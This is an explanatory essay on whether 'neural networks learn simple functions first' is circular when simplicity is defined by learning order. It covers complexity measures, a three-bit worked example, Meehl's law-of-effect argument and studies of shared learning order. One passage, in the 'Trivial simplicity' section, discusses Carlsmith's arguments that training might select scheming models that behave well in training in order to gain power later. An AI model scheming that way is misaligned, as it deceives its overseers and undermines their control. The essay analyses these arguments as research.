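# Defining simplicity as whatever gradient descent learns first, and the problem of circularity

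## What it means to say that a network learns simple functions first

A neural network has a simplicity bias if training leads it to simple functions earlier, or more often, than to complex ones that fit the data equally well. Many machine learning researchers believe that ordinary networks have this bias. They use it to explain why very large networks predict well on new data, and why those networks sometimes rely on crude shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph. But if a function counts as simple whenever a network learns it early, then "networks learn simple functions first" is close to true by definition, and what counts as simple will change with the network, the training method and the data. Whether the claim has content beyond that depends on what it means to learn one thing before another, and on whether simplicity can be measured without referring to learning.

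### From parameters to functions

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Once their values are fixed, the network computes one function, such as taking a photograph and returning a label like "truck". Here "function" means this input-output behaviour, not the parameters that produce it. Many settings of the parameters give the same function, since a tiny change to one parameter usually leaves every label unchanged.

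Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, study networks that take a string of seven bits and return a single bit. A function from a string of bits to one bit is called a Boolean function. There are 2⁷ = 128 strings of seven bits, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

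Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct labels. Gradient descent works out the direction in which a small change of the parameters θ would lower the loss L fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction of each step from a small random batch of examples, which takes much less computation but makes the path noisy. The starting values θ₀, called the initialization, are drawn at random, usually from a bell curve whose width the experimenter chooses. The architecture, initialization, optimizer and settings together make up the learner.

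Each training step changes the network's parameters and so may change the function it computes. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) uses fₜ for the classifier that the network computes after t steps. A training run produces a sequence of functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and "simple first" is a claim about the early part of that sequence.

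### Why anyone looked for a preference

A learner generalizes when it does about as well on new data as on its training data. Statistical learning theory's standard account of when this happens rests on capacity, roughly how flexibly a whole class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that low capacity guarantees a small gap between training error and error on new data, a guarantee that doesn't hold for a class that can fit any labels.

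*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that this account fits neural networks badly. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on the test set, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test set. Regularization, which means techniques that limit a model's complexity, made little difference. Using two such techniques raised the test score only to 89.05%. Random labels also did not make optimization much harder, since training time grew only by a small constant factor.

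Since the network fit the random labels, the range of functions that SGD can reach in practice (its effective capacity) cannot be small. We still need to explain why SGD finds some of the functions that fit the training data rather than others. In the seven-bit case, if Mingard and colleagues use 64 of the 128 inputs for training, 2⁶⁴ functions agree with every training label. A learner that picks one of these uniformly at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, so a learner that does better must favour some of the fitting functions over others.

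The popular guess is that gradient descent favours simple functions. Zhang and colleagues had already noted that in linear models, SGD settles on a solution with small weights even though the training objective doesn't require one. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the guess assumes a link between simplicity and generalization. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a class of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking the simplicity of a single function to generalization. Their objection leaves open whether networks prefer simple functions, but it does mean that calling a preference "simplicity" explains nothing until someone says what the word measures.

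### What comes in an order

Learning order is the sequence in which a network comes to predict parts of a task correctly during training. The parts can be examples, features or components.

We can easily define the order in which a network learns photographs by the step at which fₜ begins to label each one correctly. This does not by itself give an order over functions, because a simple rule and a complicated rule may agree on a photograph that the network gets right early.

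A feature is a property of the input that helps predict the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone is enough to classify most pictures correctly but fails on polar bears, while shape is nearly perfect but needs a more complex classifier. The paper tests whether a network relies on a feature by shuffling that feature across the examples, so that it no longer carries information about the label, and checking whether accuracy falls. Repeating such a test at intervals during training would show when the network began to use the feature.

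Features differ in predictivity and availability, which are easy to confuse. Predictivity is how well a feature predicts the label in the training data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, defines it as the fraction of examples on which feature and label agree, so it can be calculated by counting. Availability is how easily a learner can extract the feature from the input, which can depend on, for instance, the feature's size or contrast. Paren concedes that availability is much harder to define mathematically, and "easy for the learner" again comes close to meaning "learned early".

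Components are the pieces into which the target function or the data can be split. The clearest case is a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, whose target is a matrix. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) summarizes the classical result that, from a small initialization, gradient descent learns the target's principal components one at a time, strongest first, each in time inversely proportional to its strength. Other ways of splitting the target or the data give other orders. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a science of training dynamics, reviews findings that networks learn differences between the class averages first, then the covariances within the data, and later its higher-order statistics. In language models, predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early in training, and a part of the network that predicts each word from the one before it also forms early.

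### Learned first, kept to the end, most probable

The claim that networks prefer simple functions can be about which functions a network learns early in training, which function it has learned by the end, or how likely it is to learn a simple function across many training runs. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support another.

Nakkiran and colleagues make two separate claims. The first is that almost all of a network's early gains in performance come from learning something correlated with a linear classifier. The second is that the network keeps this linear part even when training continues until it fits every example. The first could be true of a training run and the second false, if the network started out nearly linear and later replaced the linear part with something else. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, mainly examine finished networks and ask which feature they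 rely on. A network that ends up using only colour may have learned colour first, but we can't tell that from the finished network alone.

In a different experiment, one draws a network's parameters at random many times, without training, and counts how often each function appears. These frequencies give every function a probability before any data are used. One can also train from each random start and count how often SGD arrives at each function that fits the training set. Mingard and colleagues argue that the two sets of frequencies roughly agree if one counts only the untrained networks that fit the training data.

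Researchers dispute how far that agreement extends. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from initializations of different widths. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, every version fitted over 99.5% of the training set, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the narrowest initialization to 58.6% for the widest. The spread was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, and it vanished with a well-tuned version of SGD. The experiment does not measure the simplicity of the resulting functions, but it shows that whether a preference present before training survives depends on the rest of the learner.

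*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) is a good example of how to keep these matters apart. It applies a single measure of complexity to random networks, networks during training, and networks that have reached zero training error, and reports the results separately.

### Measures that do not mention the learner

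An independent measure of complexity is one that anyone can compute without training the learner whose bias is in question. Paren lists more than half a dozen proposals and finds no consensus. The following are the most widely used in the literature.

A classifier is linear if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates its two labels. Shah and colleagues extend this to a scale by counting the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible. If positive and negative examples alternate in k bands along a line, the count is k − 1. The count is hard to obtain outside toy data.

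*Description length* is the length of the shortest expression or program for the function in a stated language. When the language is a general-purpose programming language, this quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute. Mingard and colleagues instead write out a Boolean function's outputs for all 2ⁿ inputs in a fixed order and apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which is low when the string repeats earlier patterns. The language must be stated because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, one can always replace an encoding that makes a given function's description short with one that makes it long.

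One measure of simplicity is *frequency*. Fourier analysis splits a function into waves, and a function is simple in this sense if it consists mostly of low-frequency waves. For Boolean functions, the waves are parities. The value of a parity depends on whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd or even, and its frequency is the number of chosen bits.

The sensitivity of a Boolean function f at an n-bit input x is the number of bits of x that change the output when flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity of f is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ inputs, and it lies between 0 and n.

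The measures are mathematically related. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions of low sensitivity also have low Kolmogorov complexity, although the reverse isn't always true. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) adds that linear functions, or sums of functions that each depend on a few bits, can approximate any function of low sensitivity. Paren expects the measures to be highly correlated in practice, except on carefully constructed functions, but many of the experiments use such functions.

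### An example on three bits

There are 256 Boolean functions on three bits, and the measures give conflicting results on just three of them: the first bit, which copies x₁; majority, which is 1 when at least two bits are 1; and parity, which is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1. Each outputs 1 on exactly half of the eight inputs, so none is easier to guess than the others. The formulas below may use AND, OR, NOT and exclusive-or (XOR, true when its two inputs differ). A formula's length is the total number of times variables appear in it.

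| Function | Outputs for 000, 001, … , 111 | Shortest formula | Length | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 00001111 | x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 00010111 | (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₂)) | 5 | 1.5 |
| Parity | 01101001 | x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃ | 3 | 3 |

The first-bit function changes its output only when the first bit is flipped, so its sensitivity is 1 on every input. Majority has sensitivity 2 on the input 110, because flipping either 1 changes the output and flipping the 0 does not. Its sensitivity is also 2 on every other input except 000 and 111, where no single flip changes the output, so its average sensitivity is (6 × 2 + 2 × 0)/8 = 1.5. Parity changes its output when any bit is flipped, so its sensitivity is 3 on every input, the maximum for a function on three bits.

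Both measures put the first bit at the bottom. They part ways over the other two functions: by formula length parity is simpler than majority, and by sensitivity it is the most complex function there is. (The short formula depends on having XOR in the language. With only AND, OR and NOT, parity needs ten mentions of a variable.)

Linearity, like sensitivity, ranks majority as simpler than parity. A single plane separates majority's labels, since they depend only on whether x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exceeds 1.5. Parity's labels alternate as that sum goes from 0 to 3, so no single plane can separate them.

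Frequency also ranks majority as simpler than parity, as sensitivity does, but this adds no evidence because the two measures are nearly the same for Boolean functions. If 0 is written as +1 and 1 as −1, parity is the product x₁x₂x₃, a single wave of frequency 3, and majority is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The squared coefficients of majority put a weight of ¾ on frequency 1 and ¼ on frequency 3, so its mean frequency is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, the same as its average sensitivity. Mean frequency equals average sensitivity for every Boolean function.

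Even sensitivity can be summarized in more than one way. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the average leaves out something important, the number of inputs with a sensitivity of zero. Majority has two such inputs on three bits, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the string. The function that returns the first bit has none at any length. By this count majority is simpler, although its average sensitivity is higher.

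The disagreement over parity matters most for the rest of the argument because gradient descent takes very long to learn parity on strings with many bits. Researchers who measure complexity by sensitivity will see this slowness as confirmation of simplicity bias, while those who measure it by the length of formulas with XOR will see a counterexample.

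## The argument that the definition is circular, and what survives it

One way to end the disagreement over parity is to call a function simple if the network learns it early, rather than choose between measures of simplicity. Anyone who can watch a training run can apply this order-based definition, but it exposes the claim that networks learn simple functions first to the charge of circularity.

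### The argument in steps

Take a learner L, and let t(L, g) be the training step at which L learns the function g.

1. By definition, g is simpler than h for L if t(L, g) < t(L, h).
2. The simplicity claim is that if g is simpler than h for L, then L learns g before h.
3. Putting the definition into the claim gives: if t(L, g) < t(L, h), then t(L, g) < t(L, h).
4. This holds for every learner and every pair of functions, so no training run could refute it.
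5. A statement that holds for every learner cannot explain why some learners generalize and others don't.

Suppose a learner mastered parity on three bits in ten steps but needed a thousand steps to learn to copy the first bit. Under the order-based definition, parity would be simpler than copying for this learner, and the learner would have a perfect simplicity bias. A learner that mastered all 256 functions in the numerical order of their output strings would also have a perfect simplicity bias.

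Step 3 is empty only because the same learner appears on both sides. If learner L fixes what counts as simple and the claim is about another learner M, the claim becomes "if t(L, g) < t(L, h), then t(M, g) < t(M, h)", which can be false. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) reports that training an image classifier on the hardest images first makes it learn more difficult images sooner. This finding is coherent because the images were ranked using other networks, which had trained in the ordinary way. If "difficult" meant "learned late in this run", the finding would be a contradiction.

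### Where the literature comes close

Shah and colleagues complained in 2020 that the notion of simplicity in this field remained vague. As long as it is vague, a writer can swap "simple" and "learned early" in the middle of an argument without anyone noticing. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that simple features are "(by definition) quickly learned" and then cite evidence for this, though a definition needs none. The work they cite, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), addresses whether networks learn features that a linear classifier can extract before they learn features that it can't, which is a factual question whose answer could be no.

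Some of Tiwari and Shenoy's test images join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and either half is enough to determine the label. Networks use only the digit. Randomizing the photograph at test time leaves accuracy unchanged, while randomizing the digit reduces it to chance. Tiwari and Shenoy call the digit the simple feature and the photograph the complex one. Most people would agree, and several independent measures would probably give the same result, but at this point the terms only reflect which feature the network uses. This matters little in their case, because they aim to suppress whatever a network picks up too readily, and they judge the method by the accuracy of the classifiers it produces. They also warn that "simple" and "complex" do not correspond one to one with "early" and "late", although researchers often use the terms interchangeably.

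In another case, a conjecture in one paper became a definition in a later one. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, noticed that after one pass through the data, networks with different random starts tended to get the same real images right. In a figure caption, they conjecture that simple patterns explain the easier examples and that networks reliably learn such patterns in the first pass. Here "easier" means "usually right after one pass", and the simple patterns are a proposed cause, which could be wrong if, for instance, the easy images merely had higher contrast. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Learning Difficulty of Data*, quote the conjecture without the words "we conjecture" and call it a "descriptive definition" of easy examples, which no finding about the images could refute.

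Zhu and colleagues point out that most existing difficulty scores, such as an example's loss in one pass or its average loss over many, come straight from training. They propose instead to measure difficulty by the model complexity at which the expected error on an example is lowest. This measure still depends on training, because complexity in their sense depends on the base network and on settings such as the learning rate and the maximum number of passes. If the number of passes is the setting that varies, an example's difficulty again depends on how long the network trains before it reaches its lowest expected error on that example.

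Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, acknowledge this kind of dependence. They write of "model-perceived" complexity, and measure it for a pair of image classes by how accurately a given network tells the two apart on test images. A network still has to train before anyone can say what is complex, although the measure uses accuracy rather than learning order. Bell and Sagun also tried to predict difficulty from the data alone, using the distance between the average images of the two classes, but this explained only about 6% of the variation.

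A sound argument can also be worded in a way that seems circular. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) contains a proof that gradient descent learns the "fast-learnable" feature before the "slow-learnable" one in a small convolutional network. But the proof distinguishes the two features by their strengths in the data, βₑ and β_d. It requires that α^(1/3) βₑ > β_d, where α is another parameter of the data distribution, and anyone can check this inequality before training starts.

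Paren repairs the definition of availability in a similar way. It defines availability as ease of learning, but its experiments set availability through d, the number of bits in a parity task. The label is the parity of half of the bits, and the network has to learn which half. There are 252 possible halves when d is 10 and 184,756 when d is 20, so d measures difficulty independently of any network.

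### A conjecture that asks only for "some measure"

The 2019 paper by Nakkiran and colleagues on learning "functions of increasing complexity" makes a claim about linear classifiers. The circularity argument does not apply to this claim, because the class of linear functions does not depend on what the network does. Conjecture 1 in the paper generalizes the claim but leaves the measure of complexity open.

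The conjecture uses mutual information. I(F; Y) is the number of bits that a classifier's prediction F gives about the label Y, and I(F; Y | G) is the number of bits that F still adds for someone who already knows the prediction G of a second classifier. The part of F's success that G accounts for is

μ(F; G) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | G)

and this is equal to I(G; Y) − I(G; Y | F).

Let Fₜ be the network's prediction after t steps. According to Conjecture 1, there are functions g₁, g₂, …, increasingly complex "under some measure of complexity", and times T₁ < T₂ < … that meet two conditions. Up to time Tᵢ, gᵢ accounts for nearly all of the network's success, so μ(Fₜ; Gᵢ) ≈ I(Fₜ; Y). After Tᵢ, the network keeps the information gᵢ gives about the label, so μ(Fₜ; Gᵢ) ≈ I(Gᵢ; Y).

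The conjecture only requires that some functions and some complexity measure exist, so one can choose both after the training run. Let gᵢ be the function the network computes at step Tᵢ, and let the complexity of a function be the step at which the network first computes it. As long as the network never computes gᵢ before step Tᵢ, the complexity of gᵢ increases with i by construction, for every learner and every dataset.

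The two conditions now look like this, with S standing for the snapshot's prediction at Tᵢ:

- for t ≤ Tᵢ, I(Fₜ; Y | S) ≈ 0
- for t > Tᵢ, I(S; Y | Fₜ) ≈ 0

Both require that the earlier of two states of the network contain no information about the label that the later one lacks. Any network that retains what it has learned therefore satisfies Conjecture 1, whatever order it learned things in, so the phrase "increasing complexity" adds no further requirement.

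Retention is a real requirement, though, because the same rise in accuracy can come with very different amounts of retention. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and a network is right on 75% of examples at an early step and 90% later, with its errors split evenly between the labels at both steps. At 75% accuracy, its predictions carry about 0.19 bits of information about the label. If all the later errors are on examples the network also got wrong at the early step, the early predictions add only about 0.02 bits to the later ones, so the network has kept 87% of its early information. If all the later errors are instead on examples it used to get right, the early predictions add about 0.17 bits, and the network has kept only 12%.

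A network that retains what it learned first may still rely more on something else once it is trained. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes image networks that learned colour first but ended up biased towards shape.

Nakkiran and colleagues concede that the right measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the initialization. That much freedom hardly rules out using training time itself as the measure. But when they test the conjecture, they measure by the number of layers in a convolutional network, which gives the conjecture much more content. Even a network that never forgot anything could fail this test, by learning what only a deep network can represent before what a shallow one can.

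### Trivial simplicity

Defining simplicity by probability causes the same trouble as defining it by order. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses the name "trivial simplicity" for the practice of calling a hypothesis simple because its prior probability is high. Imagine a town of a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" starts with a probability of about a half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish, enough to halve the possibilities. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. One can call the first hypothesis simpler for that reason, but then simpler hypotheses are more probable by definition. Occam's razor is a substantive principle because it takes a notion of simplicity from somewhere else and adds that hypotheses which are simple in that sense are more probable. (Definitions of simplicity by how often a function turns up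 among random networks face the same difficulty.)

Carlsmith needs the distinction to assess arguments that training will produce scheming models, which behave well during training in order to gain power later. One of these arguments relies on counting. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so schemers make up most of the possible models that score highly in training, and training will therefore probably select one. If all those models are equally likely at the outset, the hypothesis that training selects a schemer is simple in the trivial sense, but this doesn't imply that any individual schemer runs a simpler algorithm than a model that doesn't scheme. Someone who confused these two senses of simplicity could cite evidence that SGD is biased toward simple functions to support a conclusion that rests on counting alone.

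A separate argument is that schemers really are simpler, because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so SGD can select whichever is simplest. This argument needs an independent measure of simplicity. Carlsmith discusses two: the length of the program if the network's algorithm were rewritten in a language such as Python, and the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

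Carlsmith can use the second measure to estimate how much of an advantage this freedom gives. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label can single out any one of them, so at one parameter per bit the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters, in a model that may have a trillion. Carlsmith offers this as a rough intuition, and it rests on debatable assumptions about how networks store goals. But with trivial simplicity there would be nothing to estimate, because the advantage of scheming would just be the prior probability one had assigned to it.

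### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists argued over much the same problem in the 1940s. Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that animals tend to repeat behaviour that has satisfying consequences. Later psychologists spoke of reinforcers, and some defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens the behaviour it follows. That makes "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" look true by definition, and Leo Postman criticised the law on this ground in a review. The best-known answer is Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, published in 1950.

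Meehl begins with two ordinary meanings of "circular". A definition is circular if it explains a word using the word itself. The definition of a reinforcer does not do this, because one can measure the strength of a response without knowing anything about reinforcement. A proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion, and nobody had tried to prove the law of effect that way. The order-based definition of simplicity is not circular in either sense, since one can record training steps without any concept of simplicity. The remaining suspicion is that the law follows from the definition and so has no factual content.

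To dispel it, Meehl imagines a Martian who has never felt any need, watching a rat learn to turn right in a T-shaped maze. Turning right brings the rat nearer to a green wall, the North Pole, a dynamo across the campus and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect whether the rat learns to turn right. "Sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze" is a factual law, and because of it Meehl calls the seeds a situational reinforcer.

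The Martian then tries the seeds with other responses and finds that they also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling. A stimulus that strengthens every response the animal can learn is a *trans-situational* reinforcer. Meehl's Weak Law of Effect is that all reinforcers are trans-situational. An experimenter could refute it by finding a stimulus that strengthens one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn. The Strong Law adds that every learned increase in the strength of a response involves such a reinforcer. Psychologists were still running experiments to settle whether this was true, which would have been pointless if the law were true by definition.

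Meehl compares the definition of a reinforcer with that of force. Physicists can define force as whatever accelerates mass, but they can't deduce from that definition where forces occur. Ørsted still had to discover that a wire carrying a current exerts a force on a compass needle.

The same argument applies to neural networks. Finding that learner L learns g before h on one dataset is like the finding about seeds in the maze. If other learners also learn g before h, or if L does so again when g and h are parts of a different task, then the order measured once predicts the order elsewhere. "The network learned g early because g is simple" then means that g is one of the functions that learners of this kind have learned early in other settings.

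Bell and Sagun's main experiment has this form, with test accuracy in place of learning order. They trained networks on each of two groups of images separately and used the gap in test accuracy to measure the difference in difficulty. Then they trained new networks on both groups together to see whether the gap widened. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, it grew by a factor of about 1.19. For LeNet, an older and simpler network, it shrank to about 0.84 times its original size. The prediction that joint training favours the easier group can therefore fail, as it did for LeNet, although LeNet may have been too weak to learn much about either group.

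A later critic agreed with Meehl that the law of effect is not circular, either by definition or by proof. But the critic argued that transfer between situations is not crucial to the question, and is only one of many criteria that can justify using the law to explain a piece of behaviour.

The critic seems to be right. "Sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze" could have been false, and it would have been a discovery even if the seeds had worked nowhere else. Likewise, "this network learns g before h" is a factual claim about the network whether or not the order transfers to other learners. But "L learns first whatever L learns first" is empty no matter how many other learners learn the same things first. Transfer makes the order more useful, because it allows predictions about runs that nobody has carried out yet. Anyone who wants to make the factual claims still has to state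 them separately from the empty sentence.

### Claims that can still be false

Apart from retention, someone who accepts the order-based definition in full can still make at least four claims that training runs could refute:

1. A stable order exists. L learns g before h in most runs, whatever the random start and the shuffling of the data.
2. The order carries over to other learners, or to other tasks.
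3. The order matches an independent measure, such as description length or sensitivity.
4. The order predicts generalization. What the network learns early is what it gets right on new data.

The definition assumes the first claim by treating "the step at which L learns g" as a settled value. But the order could vary randomly from run to run. Arpit and colleagues found almost exactly this when they replaced the images with random noise. After one pass, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. When the order is random, nothing is simple or complex in the order-based sense, so "networks learn simple functions first" isn't even trivially true.

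The second claim can hold to different degrees. Wu and colleagues found that the order in which networks learn images is much more similar between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a fully connected one. This partial agreement lets researchers speak of simplicity for a family of learners. If all general-purpose learners followed the same order, as one proposal holds, researchers could speak of simplicity without specifying a learner.

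The third claim has clear failures as well as successes. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes artificial data with two features that both reveal the label. In the first, the input shifts along a line in a direction that depends on the label. In the second, the input's distance from the centre depends on the label, so the two labels form rings of different sizes in a plane. A straight boundary can separate the labels by the first feature but not by the second, so any measure based on linearity ranks the first as simpler. Yet the network learned the rings when the line pointed in a direction that suited the architecture badly. A defender of the order-based definition can reply that the rings were the simple feature for that architecture. Because the same reply is available whatever a network learns, the experiment can test the third claim but not the definition.

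Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, report a success. They measure simplicity by description length and treat learning as a problem of compression. The best hypothesis h for a dataset D is the one with the smallest total

length(h) + length(D given h)

where the second term is the cost of describing the data with the hypothesis's help. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per example, while a better rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.1. The totals for n examples are 10 + 0.5n and 100 + 0.1n, so the shortcut wins below 225 examples and the better rule wins above that. Marty and colleagues found that, as the training set grew, networks switched between features along the same path as an ideal compressor. The networks could have switched in another order, or not at all. The result concerns which feature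 a network uses for a given amount of data, however, and not the order of events within one training run.

The third claim shares a weakness with Conjecture 1. There are many independent measures, so a researcher who already knows the order can try them until one fits. The claim has its full content only if the researcher names the measure before knowing the order. Bell and Sagun's poor result with the distance between class averages likewise counts against only that measure.

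People who use simplicity to explain generalization need the fourth claim. Some evidence for it comes from individual images. For each image, Wu and colleagues recorded the pass from which a network labelled it correctly for the rest of training, and compared this with how often networks labelled it correctly when it was not in their training set. On CIFAR-10 the two rankings agreed closely, so the images that networks learn early tend to be the ones they could have labelled correctly without training on them.

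A stable learning order does not guarantee this agreement. When Arpit and colleagues gave real images random labels, networks consistently fitted some examples more readily than others across runs. The differences between examples were much smaller than with true labels, but larger than chance would produce. That order cannot predict success on new images, because random labels contain nothing to generalize.

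## Whether different learners follow the same order

A learning order found in only one network would be of little use as a measure of simplicity. Most of the evidence that different learners share an order comes from experiments with photographs, starting with comparisons of networks that differ only by chance.

### Networks that get the same photographs right

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each copy had different random initial weights and saw the training batches in a different order. At several points in training, Hacohen and colleagues measured what fraction of the copies labelled each photograph correctly.

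For most photographs, either nearly all of the 27 copies gave the right label or nearly none did. If the copies had learned independently and each was right on 60% of the photographs, about 16 copies would have labeled a typical photograph correctly. As training went on, photographs moved from the "nearly none" group to the "nearly all" group, and few moved back.

Averaging this fraction over all of training gives each photograph an accessibility score, which is higher the earlier the copies learn it. Scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another convolutional network, was 0.97. Between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet it was still 0.87, even though AlexNet's final error rate was much higher, at 45% against 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, and then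 learned others.

The shared learning order also appeared in 100 text networks that sorted programming questions by programming language, with 20 languages to choose from. It persisted when the learning rate, batch size, depth or optimizer changed. When Hacohen and colleagues split the training set at random and trained a group of networks on each part, the groups learned a common test set in almost the same order. They also built a purely linear version of one network, which averaged 43% accuracy, compared with 56% for the full network. Early in training, the full network got roughly the same images right as the linear one, which fits the claim by Nakkiran and colleagues that early learning is mostly linear.

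*Prediction depth* is the number of layers after which a trained network's final answer is effectively settled, so it doesn't involve training time. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) reports that this score, too, is consistent between architectures and random starts.

### Data on which the order disappears

Hacohen and colleagues also looked for data that networks would not learn in a shared order, and had to create it themselves. One dataset contained small striped patches in 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and stripe angle. A hundred networks with the same architecture reached similar accuracy on it, but for most of training they did not get the same patches right. In another dataset, the networks had to tell apart two clouds of points that largely overlapped, and they behaved almost as if each had learned independently.

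On such data, as on random noise, the order-based definition has no stable order to use. The results are weaker evidence about the order in which networks learn functions, because all the networks could have been approaching the same boundary between the two clouds, differing only by chance in which points near it they got right at a given moment.

Where different learners do follow the same order, that order depends on the dataset as a whole. Hacohen and colleagues found that the same example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) proposes that an example is easy if many other examples push the parameters in the same direction. Easy examples train faster than hard ones only when enough of them are present together. A model trained on hard ImageNet photographs got 17% of the easy ones right, while a model trained on other easy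 photographs got 71%. On this account, how simple a photograph is depends on how much it has in common with the rest of the dataset.

Hacohen and colleagues found no common order when the labels were random, but Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, did find agreement, using a stricter measure. They trained five networks at a time and divided the number of images that all five got right by the number that at least one got right. For five networks with 80% accuracy, this figure could be as low as zero, and it would be about 0.8⁵, or 33%, if they learned independently. On the true labels of CIFAR-10, agreement was higher than chance would give, and it was similar when the networks had four different architectures. With random labels, agreement grew more slowly but was still present.

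Both teams may be right. Hacohen and colleagues looked for images that split cleanly into learned and unlearned, which requires a strong shared order, but even a weak tendency would raise agreement above chance. Arpit and colleagues also found a weak tendency with random labels.

### Whether simpler pictures come first

If different networks agree because of something in the images, it should be possible to find out what. Pliushch and colleagues tried four image statistics as independent measures:

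- entropy, which measures how varied the brightness is within small windows of the image
- segment count, the number of regions into which a standard algorithm divides the image
- the summed strength of the edges between objects
- frequency content, the share of wave components needed to reconstruct the image almost perfectly.

On Pascal, a collection of everyday scenes, the results look like a simplicity bias. The images that all five networks had learned early had low entropy, few segments and little fine detail. They also contained fewer kinds of object (the average rose from about 1.1 to 1.4 during training), and the objects were larger. The networks tended to learn images later when people take longer to find the objects in them. The correlation between agreement and entropy was 0.88.

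That coefficient is less impressive than it sounds. It compares the level of agreement after each training pass with the average entropy of the images the networks agree on by then. Agreement rises throughout training, so anything else that rises steadily will correlate strongly with it. We can infer from the 0.88 which way average entropy drifts, but not how well an image's entropy predicts when networks will learn it. With ResNet-50 in place of DenseNet, the correlations on Pascal were weaker, and the one for frequency content vanished.

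The direction reversed on KTH-TIPS2b, a collection of close-up textures, where networks first learned the images with higher entropy, more segments and more fine detail. ImageNet showed a smaller reversal. On CIFAR-10 the statistics of the learned images barely changed during training, so they can explain little of the strong agreement there. Pliushch and colleagues suggest that the reversals occur because networks rely on texture, which would make richly textured images easier in some collections, and because the objects in ImageNet are centred with little background.

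So the networks share a learning order, but none of these statistics explains it across datasets. If simplicity means low entropy, networks learn simple images first on Pascal and complex images first on ImageNet. The problem may be that these statistics measure how cluttered a picture is, whereas a simplicity bias concerns the rule that assigns the labels. A simple rule can label a cluttered picture correctly.

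### Ease of learning as a measuring instrument

After failures like this, one might give up on independent measures and trust the learning order itself. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) defend this position in the most detail in *Cognitive Thermometers*. As linguists and logicians, they want to know why human languages have words for some meanings and not for others. They argue that languages tend to have words for meanings that are easy to learn, and they use neural networks to measure how easy a meaning is to learn.

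Their main example is quantifiers, the meanings of words such as "some" and "most". A quantifier is upward monotone if a true sentence using it stays true when the property in the sentence becomes more general. For example, if most people in Seattle like hiking, then most people in Seattle like going outdoors. "At most 3" is downward monotone, because a true sentence using it stays true when the property becomes more specific. Linguists have proposed that every simple determiner in every language is monotone in one direction or the other.

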